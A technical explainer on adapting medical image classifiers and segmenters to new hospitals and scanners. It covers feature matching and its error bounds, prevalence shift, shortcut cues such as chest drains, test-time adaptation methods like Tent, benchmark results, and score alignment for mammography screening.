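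Across all eleven transfers, the best adapted model averaged 84.5% and the model trained on target data averaged 87.5%. The unadapted network scored below both. The 84.5% is optimistic because the researchers used the target labels to pick the best from a large pool of models, which a hospital without labels could not have done reliably.

For the three brain MRI shifts in the M3DA table, the target-trained networks in the last column each learned from fewer than 30 labelled scans and beat every method that used unlabelled ones. When the structure to be outlined looks much the same in everyone, labelling a few dozen scans can help more than using an unlabelled archive.

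## Why matching can make a model worse

A model is sometimes less accurate on a new hospital's scans after adaptation than before, which is called negative transfer. This happened in M3DA when researchers added CycleGAN to augmentation for brain MRI at a new field strength.

Matching can also work very well. *International Multi-Centre Validation of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes domain-adversarial training, the method behind DANN, on retinal scans from several devices. A network trained on one device classified 95% of the normal scans from another device as abnormal. After adaptation without labels from the new device, sensitivity on that device was 98.38% and specificity was 89.11%. The main change was the device, and matching works best on acquisition shift. Under other shifts, the same method can make the model worse for the patients it was meant to help.

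### What limits the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how often a classifier can be wrong in a new domain. If $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the share of source patients whom classifier $h$ gets wrong, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ the share of target patients, then

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \varepsilon_{\text{joint}}.$$

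A developer can measure the source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ on labelled source images.

The distance $d(S,T)$ compares the source and target images by how often two classifiers of the chosen design disagree on each set. It is twice the largest difference between the two disagreement rates over all possible pairs of classifiers. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so unlabelled images are enough to estimate the distance. In practice, researchers approximate it by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. The fewer mistakes this classifier makes, the larger the estimated distance.

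The joint error $\varepsilon_{\text{joint}}$ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of the given design can reach. Computing it requires target labels, because it includes errors on target patients.

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint classifier, $h^*$. On target patients, the error rate of $h$ is at most the error rate of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on target patients exceeds their rate on source patients by at most half the distance. On source patients they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

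If the source error is 5%, half the distance is 10% and the joint error is 2%, the target error is at most 17%. A hospital can't use the formula this way, though, because the full theorem adds an allowance for estimating the distance from a limited number of images. For a linear classifier on UNI's 1,024 features and 10,000 unlabelled images from each hospital, the allowance alone is about 5.7, well above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 60 million images from each hospital. The bound is useful mainly because it includes the joint error, which matching ignores.

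Feature matching lowers the source error and the distance, both of which are measured during training, but it also changes the features and therefore the joint error. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath showed in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) that the joint error on a network's features is never smaller than the joint error on the original images and may grow during matching. If the network discards a detail that matters only for target patients, the source error stays low and the distance shrinks, so the training record does not reveal the problem.

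### When the disease rates differ

Suppose half the patients in the developer's collection (the source) are ill, but only 10% of those at the new hospital (the target) are. Suppose also that training gives the source and target features exactly the same distribution, and that the classifier makes no mistakes on source images. The classifier then flags half of the source patients, and therefore also half of the target patients, or 500 in every 1,000. Only 100 of those 1,000 are ill, so at least 400 of the flagged patients are healthy.

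| Per 1,000 patients | Source | Target, best case | Target, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| Ill and missed | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Healthy and flagged | 0 | 400 | 500 |
| Healthy and cleared | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| Mistakes | 0 | 400 | 600 |

Making the two sets of features agree requires giving at least 400 healthy people the features of ill people. If the disease looked the same at both hospitals, the same classifier would make no mistakes at the target hospital without matching.

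The opposite case is more dangerous. If 10% of source patients and 50% of target patients are ill, a perfectly matched classifier flags only 100 of every 1,000 target patients, so it misses at least 400 of the 500 who are ill.

If the match is perfect, the target error is generally at least the difference between the source and target disease rates. In the pneumonia study, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films and 1.0% of Indiana's were labeled as showing pneumonia, so a perfectly matched model would misclassify at least 332 of every 1,000 Indiana films. Developers can also create this difference during training. Castro and colleagues warn that showing a network extra ill patients, a common way to balance the classes, causes a prevalence shift.

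Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general result of this kind. For features $f$ and labels $y$,

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{JS}(y_S, y_T) - d_{JS}(f_S, f_T)\right)^2,$$

provided that the labels differ at least as much as the features do. The Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$ is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. Its square is the average divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. Here the rates are 0.5 and 0.1, and the midpoint is 0.3, so

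$$d_{JS}^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.5\log_2\tfrac{0.5}{0.3} + 0.5\log_2\tfrac{0.5}{0.7}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.1\log_2\tfrac{0.1}{0.3} + 0.9\log_2\tfrac{0.9}{0.7}\right) \approx 0.147.$$

With perfectly matched features and no source error, the target error is at least half of that, about 0.073. The bound therefore guarantees only about 73 mistakes per 1,000 patients, while the direct count gives 400. Zhao and colleagues say that their bound is not the tightest.

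The same counting argument applies when the matching is imperfect. If the features still differ enough that the share of patients the classifier flags differs by $t$ between the two hospitals, the two error rates add up to at least $0.4 - t$. An accurate classifier therefore needs some mismatch between the hospitals' features when their disease rates differ.

Experiments show the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues ran DANN on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits, with different proportions of each digit. Accuracy on the target digits rose within the first ten rounds and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source digits kept improving. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur, 2026) reports a similar curve for a network moved from NIH to Stanford chest X-rays. AUC at Stanford rose early and then dropped as the weight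 on matching increased. The experiment did not separate disease rates from other differences between the two collections, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. In either case, a hospital without labels would not know when to stop.

*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of changed class proportions. It covers 560 pairs of source and target data from 14 datasets, mostly non-medical but including Camelyon's lymph-node tiles, with target proportions ranging from unchanged to extremely lopsided. It compares 13 adaptation methods with a network trained on source data alone. The methods often helped when the proportions stayed close. On image data, when the proportions differed most, every method tended to do worse than the unadapted network except Noisy Student, a form of self-training that doesn't try to match features. Other methods that train on their own predictions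 did fail, so avoiding DANN is not enough to avoid the problem.

### When the disease looks different

Matching can make a model worse even when two hospitals have equal disease rates. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, warns that matching overall distributions may fail when a disease appears differently at the two hospitals.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which matching alone causes the errors. Each patient has a single measurement. At the source hospital, the values run from −1 to 0, and patients above −0.5 are ill. At the target hospital, they run from 1 to 2, and patients below 1.5 are ill. Half the patients are ill at each hospital. A rule that labels everyone between −0.5 and 1.5 as ill classifies every patient correctly.

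Adding 1 to each source value and subtracting 1 from each target value matches the two sets. Both now run from 0 to 1, and the distance between them is zero. But the ill patients lie above 0.5 at the source and below 0.5 at the target. For any value, every rule is right at one hospital and wrong at the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%. A classifier that is perfect on the source patients is therefore wrong about every target patient. In the Ben-David bound, matching has raised the joint error from 0 to 1. The lower bound does not reveal this failure. It is 0 here because it depends only on the difference in disease rates.

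A milder version of this might happen at a clinic in a region where many healthy people have scars from old tuberculosis. Matching could pair their scars with active disease in the source images, and pair the faint signs of early disease with healthy lungs.

### Shortcuts that survive matching

Matching pushes a network to drop cues more common at one hospital than at the other. It has no effect on a shortcut equally common at both. If a quarter of the X-rays at each hospital show a chest drain, a domain classifier can't use the drain to tell the hospitals apart, and the network can still diagnose a collapsed lung from it.

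Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, measured how strong this cue can be. They trained a DenseNet-121 on Stanford films chosen so that three-quarters of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and most of the other patients did not. The AUC was 0.995 on test films that followed this pattern. It was 0.23 on films that broke the pattern, where patients with a collapsed lung had no drain and patients without a collapsed lung had one. An AUC below 0.5 means that the network usually gave the higher score to the patient without a collapsed lung. The test set had only 100 films, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

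Removing more information doesn't reliably solve the problem either. According to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), forcing features to be the same across groups can remove a shortcut, suppress a medically meaningful difference, or both. Bouaziz and colleagues compared three ways of removing traces of an image's origin from chest X-ray features, and the method that removed the most also lost the most diagnostic performance.

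### Why unlabelled images can't settle the question

Johansson and colleagues describe a case in which two features fit all the available data equally well but only one is right. In a clinical version, the source hospital images patients on a ward, where everyone with a collapsed lung already has a drain. The target hospital images new arrivals, who have no drain yet, and patients whose lungs have re-expanded but who still have a drain.

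| Patients | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 500 | 0 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 0 | 500 |
| Normal lung, drain | 0 | 500 |
| Normal lung, no drain | 500 | 0 |

A network could diagnose from signs of disease in the lung or from a chest drain, since both predict the source labels perfectly. Each is present in half the patients at both hospitals, so the distance between the hospitals' feature distributions is zero whichever one the network uses. At the target hospital, only the patients without the disease have drains, so a classifier that uses the drain is wrong every time, while one that uses the lung makes no mistakes.

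More unlabelled scans would not help, because they show that drains and collapsed lungs no longer occur together but not which of the two the labels refer to. A few labelled films of untreated patients would resolve the ambiguity, as would a radiologist checking what the network was using.

Developers may learn even less from unlabelled images in outlining tasks. Castro and colleagues argue that when an expert draws an outline by looking at the image, more unlabelled images provide no information, in principle, about how experts draw. They acknowledge that the extra images can still make an imperfect model more stable in practice.

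Some of the harm comes from requiring too much similarity. In the prevalence example, the source collection contained ill and healthy patients who looked like those at the target, only in different proportions. Johansson and colleagues therefore propose penalising a network only when target patients fall where there are few or no source patients. A difference in disease rates alone then adds no penalty. The rule doesn't resolve the drain example, because a network using either feature alone would place every target patient among source patients.

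### Estimating the new disease rate

If the disease rate is the only thing that changed, a hospital can correct for it. It may know the rate from an epidemiological study. Otherwise, it can estimate the rate from the share $q$ of its patients whom the model flags. If the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same as at the source, the rate is

$$\pi_T = \frac{q - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

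If a model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 flags 27% of patients at the new hospital, the estimated disease rate there is (0.27 − 0.20)/0.70, or 10%. This estimate uses no labels from there.

A small hospital will get only a rough estimate, because with 200 scans chance alone can move it by about nine percentage points in either direction. With 10,000 scans, chance can move it by just over one point. A model that barely beats guessing gives no usable estimate, since the denominator is close to zero.

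The main risk is that the scanner has changed too. If the new machine lowers the model's specificity to 0.74, the model would also flag 27% of patients when the disease rate is only 2%. The hospital would then estimate a rate of 10%, five times the true one.

Even a seemingly simple change in disease rate may come with other changes. Garg and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where the share of positive patients changed along with treatment, the ages of infected people and the virus itself.

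### Matching within each class

The estimated rate can also repair the matching. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, start from a weaker assumption than identical images. They require only that some set of features makes ill patients look alike at both hospitals, and healthy patients likewise:

$$P_S(f\mid y) = P_T(f\mid y) \quad \text{for every label } y.$$

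They call this generalised label shift. The images may differ between scanners as long as the network can produce features that don't.

Their method weights each source image by $w_y = P_T(y)/P_S(y)$ when it compares the hospitals. In the example above, an ill source patient counts 0.2 and a healthy one 1.8, so the source collection behaves like one in which 10% of patients are ill. With a perfect match, a perfect classifier then flags 100 of 1,000 target patients instead of 500. The program estimates the weights from its own predictions, using a version of the formula for $\pi_T$ that handles any number of classes, and updates them after each pass through the data.

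If ill patients look the same at both hospitals, and so do healthy ones, the two hospitals' error rates add up to at most twice the source error rate of the worst class. For example, if a classifier misses 5% of ill source patients and flags 3% of healthy ones, the two error rates add up to at most 10%, whatever the target's disease rate. The assumption fails when the disease looks different at the target hospital, as with melanoma in children, and nobody can check it without target labels.

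Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested the method on digits and photographs of objects. When class proportions were fairly similar, the weighted version of DANN beat the ordinary one by 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset. When the researchers made the proportions differ more, the gain was 5.6 to 9.3 points. The accuracies behind these gains are inflated for every method, because the researchers reported the best accuracy on the target test data at any point in training.

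Garg and colleagues chose the stopping point from source data instead, as a hospital without labels would have to. In their benchmark, the weighted DANN improved on the ordinary one but still often did worse than the unadapted network under severe shifts. A simpler correction, which balances the classes before adaptation, worked better. Each pass draws equal numbers of source images from each class, and equal numbers of target images from each class that the current model predicts. Any adaptation method can then run on these balanced sets. At the end, the program estimates the target class proportions and multiplies the classifier's probabilities by them. This often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy when the class proportions differed greatly between source and target, and changed it by less than half a point when they did not. The correction still depends on the model's predictions being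 accurate enough to balance the target images.

### Correcting the scores instead

When only the disease rate differs, a hospital can keep the network unchanged and use Bayes' rule to correct its scores for prevalence. If half the source patients and 10% of the target patients are ill, a target patient with an original score of 0.9 has an even chance of being ill.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) tested the effect of changes in disease prevalence on 30 medical classification tasks. Its workflow recalibrates a trained classifier to the new hospital's estimated prevalence without new labels. The later journal article, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), reports that ignoring a change in prevalence can severely distort calibration, the choice of threshold and performance estimates. It also found that software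 could estimate the new prevalence accurately from the data, and that the workflow could lead to better decisions and more reliable performance estimates than current practice. These results apply to changes in prevalence, and recalibration will not restore the model's ranking of cases if a new scanner has also damaged it.

A related correction can reduce reliance on a known shortcut. In Kina and Petersen's data, films with a drain were much more likely to show a collapsed lung, so the network learned a different starting probability for films with and without one. Suppose the rate is 75% among films with a drain and 25% among those without, and one film from each group scores 0.5. Using Bayes' formula to adjust both groups to a common rate of 50% lowers the score of the film with the drain to 0.25 and raises the other to 0.75. The first score falls because half of it came from the drain's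 association with the disease.

Kina and Petersen recalibrated the two groups separately in this way, without retraining the network. The AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 on the films that broke the pattern and fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on those that followed it. The network had therefore also learned something about the lung, but the drain had outweighed it in the predictions. The method requires knowing whether each new film contains a drain, and it cannot correct for a shortcut that nobody has identified.

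## Adapting when the training images cannot be sent

Matching compares a hospital's scans with the developer's labelled training images, which many developers cannot release. Without those images, the hospital has only the trained model and its own unlabelled scans. It can retrain the model on those scans before using it (source-free adaptation), adjust the model while using it on patients' scans (test-time adaptation), or leave the model unchanged and correct its scores.

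### What the developer hands over

*Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Fang, Yap and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes white-box from black-box adaptation. In white-box adaptation, the hospital receives the model's weights and can continue training them. In black-box adaptation, it can only submit images through an interface and collect the predictions. If that interface runs on the developer's servers, the hospital has to send out its scans, which its own rules may forbid. Sharing weights also carries some privacy risk, because they can reveal details of the training patients.

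The weights often include summary statistics of the training images. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal values on a common scale. For each channel, which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at every point of the image, these layers store the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over the training images. A scanner that makes sharper or brighter images produces different means and variances, so later layers receive values outside the range they were trained on.

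Yin, Liu and Wang (2025), in *DDFP*, a method for outlining organs, correct these statistics before they do anything else. They pass the hospital's scans through the network in batches and update each stored mean:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = (1-\rho)\,\mu_{\text{old}} + \rho\,\mu_{\text{batch}}.$$

The variance is updated in the same way, and $\rho$ sets how quickly both change. If a stored mean is 0.40, the hospital's scans average 0.60 and $\rho$ is 0.1, one batch moves the mean to 0.42 and twenty batches move it to about 0.58. The update needs no labels and leaves the weights unchanged.

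The stored statistics can also be used to translate the hospital's scans into the developer's style. A program alters each scan until its channel means and variances match the stored ones, with the aim of leaving the anatomy unchanged. Fang and colleagues caution that the statistics describe style and very little content. The approach therefore suits a new scanner better than a new kind of patient or disease.

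### Losses that replace the labelled images

Without labelled source images to keep the diagnosis accurate, the developer or hospital has to build the whole loss from the model's own predictions.

Entropy minimisation is the usual starting point, but without source labels nothing stops a network from giving every patient the same confident answer. Many methods therefore add a class-balance term, which rewards variety across patients:

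$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i) - H(\bar p),$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction for patient $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) lists this idea under the name mutual information maximisation. If a network gives every patient a score of 0.01, both terms are 0.056 and the loss is zero. If it gives half the patients 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the loss is 0.325 − 0.693, or −0.368, so training prefers the varied answer.

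In screening, the same term favours networks that raise too many alarms. Suppose 1% of women have cancer and a network is certain and correct about all of them. Its loss is −0.056. A network that confidently flags half the women has a far lower loss, −0.693, although nearly all its alarms are false. To avoid this, the hospital can penalise the distance between $\bar p$ and the expected disease rate, but it has to know that rate.

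Pseudo-labels are the third common replacement. Yin and colleagues use only the reliable regions of each predicted outline, and add an entropy loss and a loss that keeps the channel statistics close to the developer's. They train only the layers that deal mainly with image style, because a few uncertain labels provide too little information to retrain a whole network.

*Unified and Semantically Grounded Domain Adaptation for Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) found that many source-free methods failed on AMOS22, a collection of abdominal scans, because the unadapted model's outlines were already very poor. For this reason, Yin and colleagues correct the statistics before making any pseudo-labels.

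Recent methods also try to approximate the missing images. In *SymmAdapt*, Grossman, Cahan and Greenspan (2026) use an image-generating model to produce pseudo-labels and synthetic source-like scans from the hospital's unlabelled scans. They then train the network on a mix of real target scans and synthetic ones so that it retains what it learned from the source. They report that the method outperforms other source-free methods and is competitive with methods that keep the source data.

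### Tent: adjusting the model during use

Source-free adaptation can take many rounds of training on a stored archive. Tent, the method on which most later test-time methods build, adapts in a single pass as scans arrive. Wang and colleagues designed it to change as little of the model as possible. In each normalisation layer, a channel value $x$ becomes

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

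Tent discards the stored $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and computes new ones from the current batch of scans. It then calculates the average entropy of the batch's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

summed over the classes $c$, and shifts only the scale $\gamma$ and the offset $\beta$ in the direction that lowers it:

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \gamma}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \beta}.$$

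These scales and offsets make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. All other weights, including those of the final classifier, stay fixed. By default, the model makes its predictions for a batch before updating, so each update first affects the predictions for the next batch.

On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially corrupted photographs, Tent's error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% from recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ alone. A network trained on photographed house numbers misread 18.2% of handwritten digits, and one pass of Tent reduced this to 10.0%. Adapting from handwritten digits to house numbers is harder, and there Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, while a method that kept the source images lowered it to 38.7%. Both digit results fit the idea that minimizing entropy helps when most predictions are already right.

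### Why small batches and confident errors make it drift

Because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch, a patient's result depends on who else is in it. Suppose one channel has a value of 3 for ill patients and about 1 for healthy ones. In a batch that is half ill, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so ill patients are normalized to +1 and healthy ones to −1. In a batch of only healthy patients, half at 0.9 and half at 1.1, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the healthy patients at 1.1 are also normalized to +1. Real networks also average over every point of each image, which softens the effect.

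Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, found that adaptation is destabilised by small batches, batches that mix several kinds of shift, and batches dominated by one class. A hospital can easily meet all three conditions, for example when one computer processes a few scans at a time from several machines and nearly all the patients are healthy. In their experiments, networks that compute normalisation statistics within each image were more stable, but some still collapsed and assigned every image to the same class.

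The entropy update explains the collapse. For a two-class model with weighted sum $z$ and score $p$, the slope of the entropy is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z} = -z\,p(1-p).$$

An update therefore moves a score further from 0.5. The effect is zero at 0.5 and strongest near 0.18 and 0.82. An ill patient with a score of 0.18 contributes about 4.5 times as much to the update as one with a score of 0.45, and in the wrong direction. All patients share $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so if many ill patients score around 0.18, the update lowers other patients' scores too. The next batch then starts with more low scores.

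Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) observed this on Camelyon's lymph-node tiles in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*. They trained a network at one hospital and applied entropy minimisation at two others, where about half the tiles show tumour.

| Share of tiles called tumour | True | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Hospital 5 | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

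At hospital 4, adaptation brought the share close to the truth. At hospital 5, more than half the tumour tiles had features on the healthy side of the classifier's boundary before adaptation. Entropy minimisation cannot move that boundary, so it pulled these tiles together with the healthy ones, and the network ended up classifying every tile as healthy. Average entropy is low at that point, so a hospital that monitored only the model's confidence would conclude that adaptation had worked.

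Many methods try to prevent collapse by skipping unreliable scans. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* describes EATA, which leaves out scans with high entropy because adapting on them can hurt performance. Niu and colleagues also leave these scans out, look for weights where small changes barely affect the entropy, and restore the original model when average entropy falls low enough to suggest collapse. But if the model gives an ill patient's scan a score of 0.05, the scan has low entropy and passes the filter even though the model is wrong. Filtering also discards scans when there are few to begin with.

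Nielen and colleagues instead weight each scan's entropy by $1/(K\hat P)$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $\hat P$ is the share of scans that received the same prediction. At hospital 5, each tile classified as tumour would initially have a weight of 3.3 and each tile classified as healthy a weight of 0.59. This prevented collapse in their tests. The correction is riskier in screening, where a model that flags 1% of scans would give each flagged scan about 100 times the weight of a cleared one, even though many of the flags are false alarms. Results from the Camelyon hospitals do not measure this risk because their classes are equal in size.

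### Twenty methods on seven kinds of image

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, compared 20 methods for outlining organs and lesions in the MedSeg-TTA benchmark. For each of seven kinds of imaging, they trained the same standard network, a U-Net, on a source collection, then adapted it to a target collection without access to the source data. For brain tumours, they trained the network on 1,350 MRI cases of adult glioma and used it to outline tumours in 60 cases from sub-Saharan Africa, where scanners, protocols and patients differed. The table gives Dice overlap on the target scans, and its last column shows how many of the 20 methods scored below the unadapted network.

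| Task | Source → target | Not adapted | Tent | Best method | Methods that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, MRI | 1,350 → 60 cases | 0.595 | 0.648 | 0.668 | 2 |
| Liver, CT | 131 → 20 cases | 0.660 | 0.692 | 0.850 | 0 |
| Thyroid nodules, ultrasound | 2,879 → 637 images | 0.481 | 0.555 | 0.833 | 1 |
| Bowel glands, tissue slides | 14,015 → 2,208 tiles | 0.803 | 0.789 | 0.871 | 14 |
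| Skin lesions, dermoscopy | 2,000 → 200 images | 0.853 | 0.856 | 0.926 | 11 |
| Eye, fundus images | 454 → 290 images | 0.895 | 0.902 | 0.932 | 4 |
| Lungs, chest X-ray | 662 → 138 images | 0.909 | 0.933 | 0.966 | 2 |

Of the 140 combinations of method and task, 34 made the network worse. These cases were concentrated in tissue slides and skin images, where the unadapted network had lost relatively little performance. Large gains came mostly on tasks where it had done badly, such as ultrasound and CT. The "best method" column overstates the gains to expect in practice because choosing the best method requires target labels.

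SFDA-FSM performed best on five of the seven tasks. According to Yin and colleagues, it uses the statistics stored in the source model to generate images with the source's style and the target's content. On MRI, it improved the outline of the tumour's core but lowered Dice for the whole tumour, including the surrounding swelling, from 0.747 to 0.676.

Average Dice hides other losses of this kind. Only 6 of the 20 methods improved on the unadapted network for the whole brain tumour. Tent raised Dice from 0.523 to 0.615 for the part that brightens with contrast agent, but lowered it from 0.747 to 0.729 for the whole tumour. Yu and colleagues explain that the edge of the swelling is diffuse, so methods that reward confidence tend to shrink the outline towards the obvious core. A radiotherapy plan based on such an outline could miss tissue at the margin.

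On liver CT, Tent improved Dice but increased HD95, a measure of boundary error, from 13.9 to 23.1. HD95 is the distance within which 95% of the points on one outline lie from the other, so it is sensitive to stray regions far from the organ.

### Does adaptation help a good starting model?

The brain tumour network in MedSeg-TTA was weak even on held-out source cases, with a Dice of 0.705. In *VISTA*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same African collection of 60 cases but started from a network that scored 0.784 on it without adaptation. Tent lowered this to 0.778, and SmaRT, which had the second-best average on this task in MedSeg-TTA, lowered it to 0.722. Five of the eight existing methods they tested scored below the unadapted network.

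The study's own method, VISTA, reached 0.803. It exchanges parts of the image content between a patient's different MRI sequences and trains only on points where the prediction hardly changes. Its gain of about two points is modest for a method tested by its designers. The two studies prepared the scans differently, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the results suggest that some of the gains in MedSeg-TTA would shrink or vanish with a better original model.

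Adaptation can also do more harm when predictions are already good. *HD-TTA* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) therefore adapts only doubtful cases. Its program adjusts an outline if the predicted tumour is tiny, or if more than 5% of it has an uncertain score. On 99 children's brain tumour scans, a strong network trained on adults had a Dice of 0.865 before adaptation. Adapting only the 24% of cases that the program flagged raised Dice to 0.873, while adapting every case lowered it to 0.854, because the adjustment removed real tumour from outlines that had been right.

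Selection did not help when the disease was different. The same network, trained on gliomas, had a Dice of only 0.128 on meningiomas, which grow from the membranes around the brain. The program flagged 99% of cases and produced fewer false regions, but Dice fell to 0.106. No method in the comparison exceeded 0.133, so a hospital in that position needs labelled meningioma images.

### Prediction alignment

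A model can rank patients well on a new scanner and still flag far too many or too few of them. For this problem a hospital does not need to change the network at all. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, proposed correcting the scores by a method they call unsupervised prediction alignment. Several of them worked at Kheiron, a company that developed AI for reading mammograms. The method applies histogram matching to the model's scores instead of to the images:

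1. Collect the model's scores on a reference set, such as the scans the developer used to choose the threshold, and on recent unlabelled scans from the new scanner. Work out the cumulative distribution of each.
2. Fit a curve of straight segments that maps each percentile of the new scores to the same percentile of the reference scores.
3. Pass every later score from that scanner through the curve, and apply the old threshold to the result.

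In symbols, the corrected score is $p' = F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(F_{\text{new}}(p))$. The following invented percentiles show the effect for a threshold of 0.40.

| Percentile | Reference scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 80th | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 90th | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 95th | 0.60 | 0.85 |

At a threshold of 0.40, the model flags 10% of patients on the reference scanner. On the new scanner, 0.40 is at about the 62nd percentile of scores, so the same threshold would flag about 38%. Matching percentiles between the two scanners corrects this. For example, a score of 0.625 on the new scanner is halfway between the 80th and 90th percentiles, which corresponds to 0.325 on the reference scanner, so that patient is no longer flagged. When all scores are corrected this way, the model again flags 10% of patients.

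The hospital needs only the reference scores, a list of numbers, and not the images used to compute them. The method also works when the hospital can see only the model's output.

#### The mammography results

Roschewitz and colleagues trained a network on 12,285 British breast-screening cases, a set with extra cancers. They set its threshold on scans from a Hologic machine so that sensitivity equalled specificity, then tested it on three other manufacturers' machines. They measured performance with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and ranges from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one.

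| New scanner | Country | Cases | Youden's index before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 4,152 | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | Britain | 3,904 | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE Healthcare | Britain | 4,115 | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Alignment restored the model's performance on the Giotto scans. On the other two, it slightly lowered the index and mainly restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. That balance matters because a test with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90 has the same index as one with 0.80 for both, but misses 50% more cancers. On tissue tiles from two new hospitals, the index also barely changed, from 0.868 to 0.864 and from 0.859 to 0.863.

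The large gain came from a single scanner, the only one outside Britain. The Hungarian women, their screening programme and the local image processing may all have differed from the British ones, so the study does not show that the scanner caused the drop. The correction worked regardless of the cause because the ranking of the women had remained good.

An alignment set of 250 cases, or 1,000 images, was enough to restore the balance between sensitivity and specificity, and results were stable with 500 cases. A busy screening site collects that many within days. Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a hospital that gradually replaces a scanner, adds a second one, or receives a software update that sharpens its images. Each week they recalculated the curve for each scanner from the previous two weeks' scans, and sensitivity and specificity stayed close to each other throughout.

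Moving the threshold instead of aligning would flag much the same patients, but with alignment the scores keep their old meaning. In one example, calibration error was 0.13 on the reference scans, 0.29 on the new scanner before alignment and 0.14 after.

#### What the method assumes

Alignment doesn't change the ranking of patients, so it doesn't change the AUC. If a new scanner hides signs of disease, alignment can return the number of alarms to its earlier level, but it can't restore their accuracy.

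It also assumes that the disease is about as common as in the reference set. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill, and a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 flags 260 of the 1,000. Then the disease rate doubles while the scanner stays the same.

| Per 1,000 patients | Old rate | Doubled rate, scores unchanged | Doubled rate, scores aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 400 | 400 |
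| Flagged | 260 | 420 | 260 |
| Ill and missed | 20 | 40 | At least 140 |

The program lowers the extra high scores as if a scanner fault had caused them. It always flags 260 patients, so it must miss at least 140 of the 400 who are ill.

Alignment does far less harm in breast screening. With 10 cancers per 1,000 women, the same model flags 108 women. If the cancer rate doubles, it would flag 116 without alignment and 108 with it, and most of the eight women no longer flagged are probably healthy. The good mammography results are therefore weak evidence that alignment would work in a chest clinic during an epidemic.

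A hospital that knows its new disease rate can resample the reference set to match it. If the cause of a change is unknown, Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction until someone has investigated, and suggest a delay of a few days to allow this. Regulators would have to approve automatic correction in advance. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes using the gap between the two score distributions as an alarm for a changed disease rate. A new scanner can cause the same gap, so the alarm alone is not enough to choose the right correction.

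### Borrowing the disease rate from a larger model

In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (November 2026), Gao, Kwon and Ramirez trained small, fast networks to imitate large foundation models, a process called distillation. The task was to distinguish dividing cells from lookalikes in breast cancer slides from three scanners, and they held out one scanner at a time for testing. The small network ranked cells well on the unseen scanner, but its threshold for labelling a cell as dividing no longer fitted.

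They then compared three ways of setting the threshold and resampled the cells to vary the share that were dividing. The second method below flags the same share of cells as on the old scanners, which is what prediction alignment does at a single threshold. The scores are F1, averaged over the three scanners.

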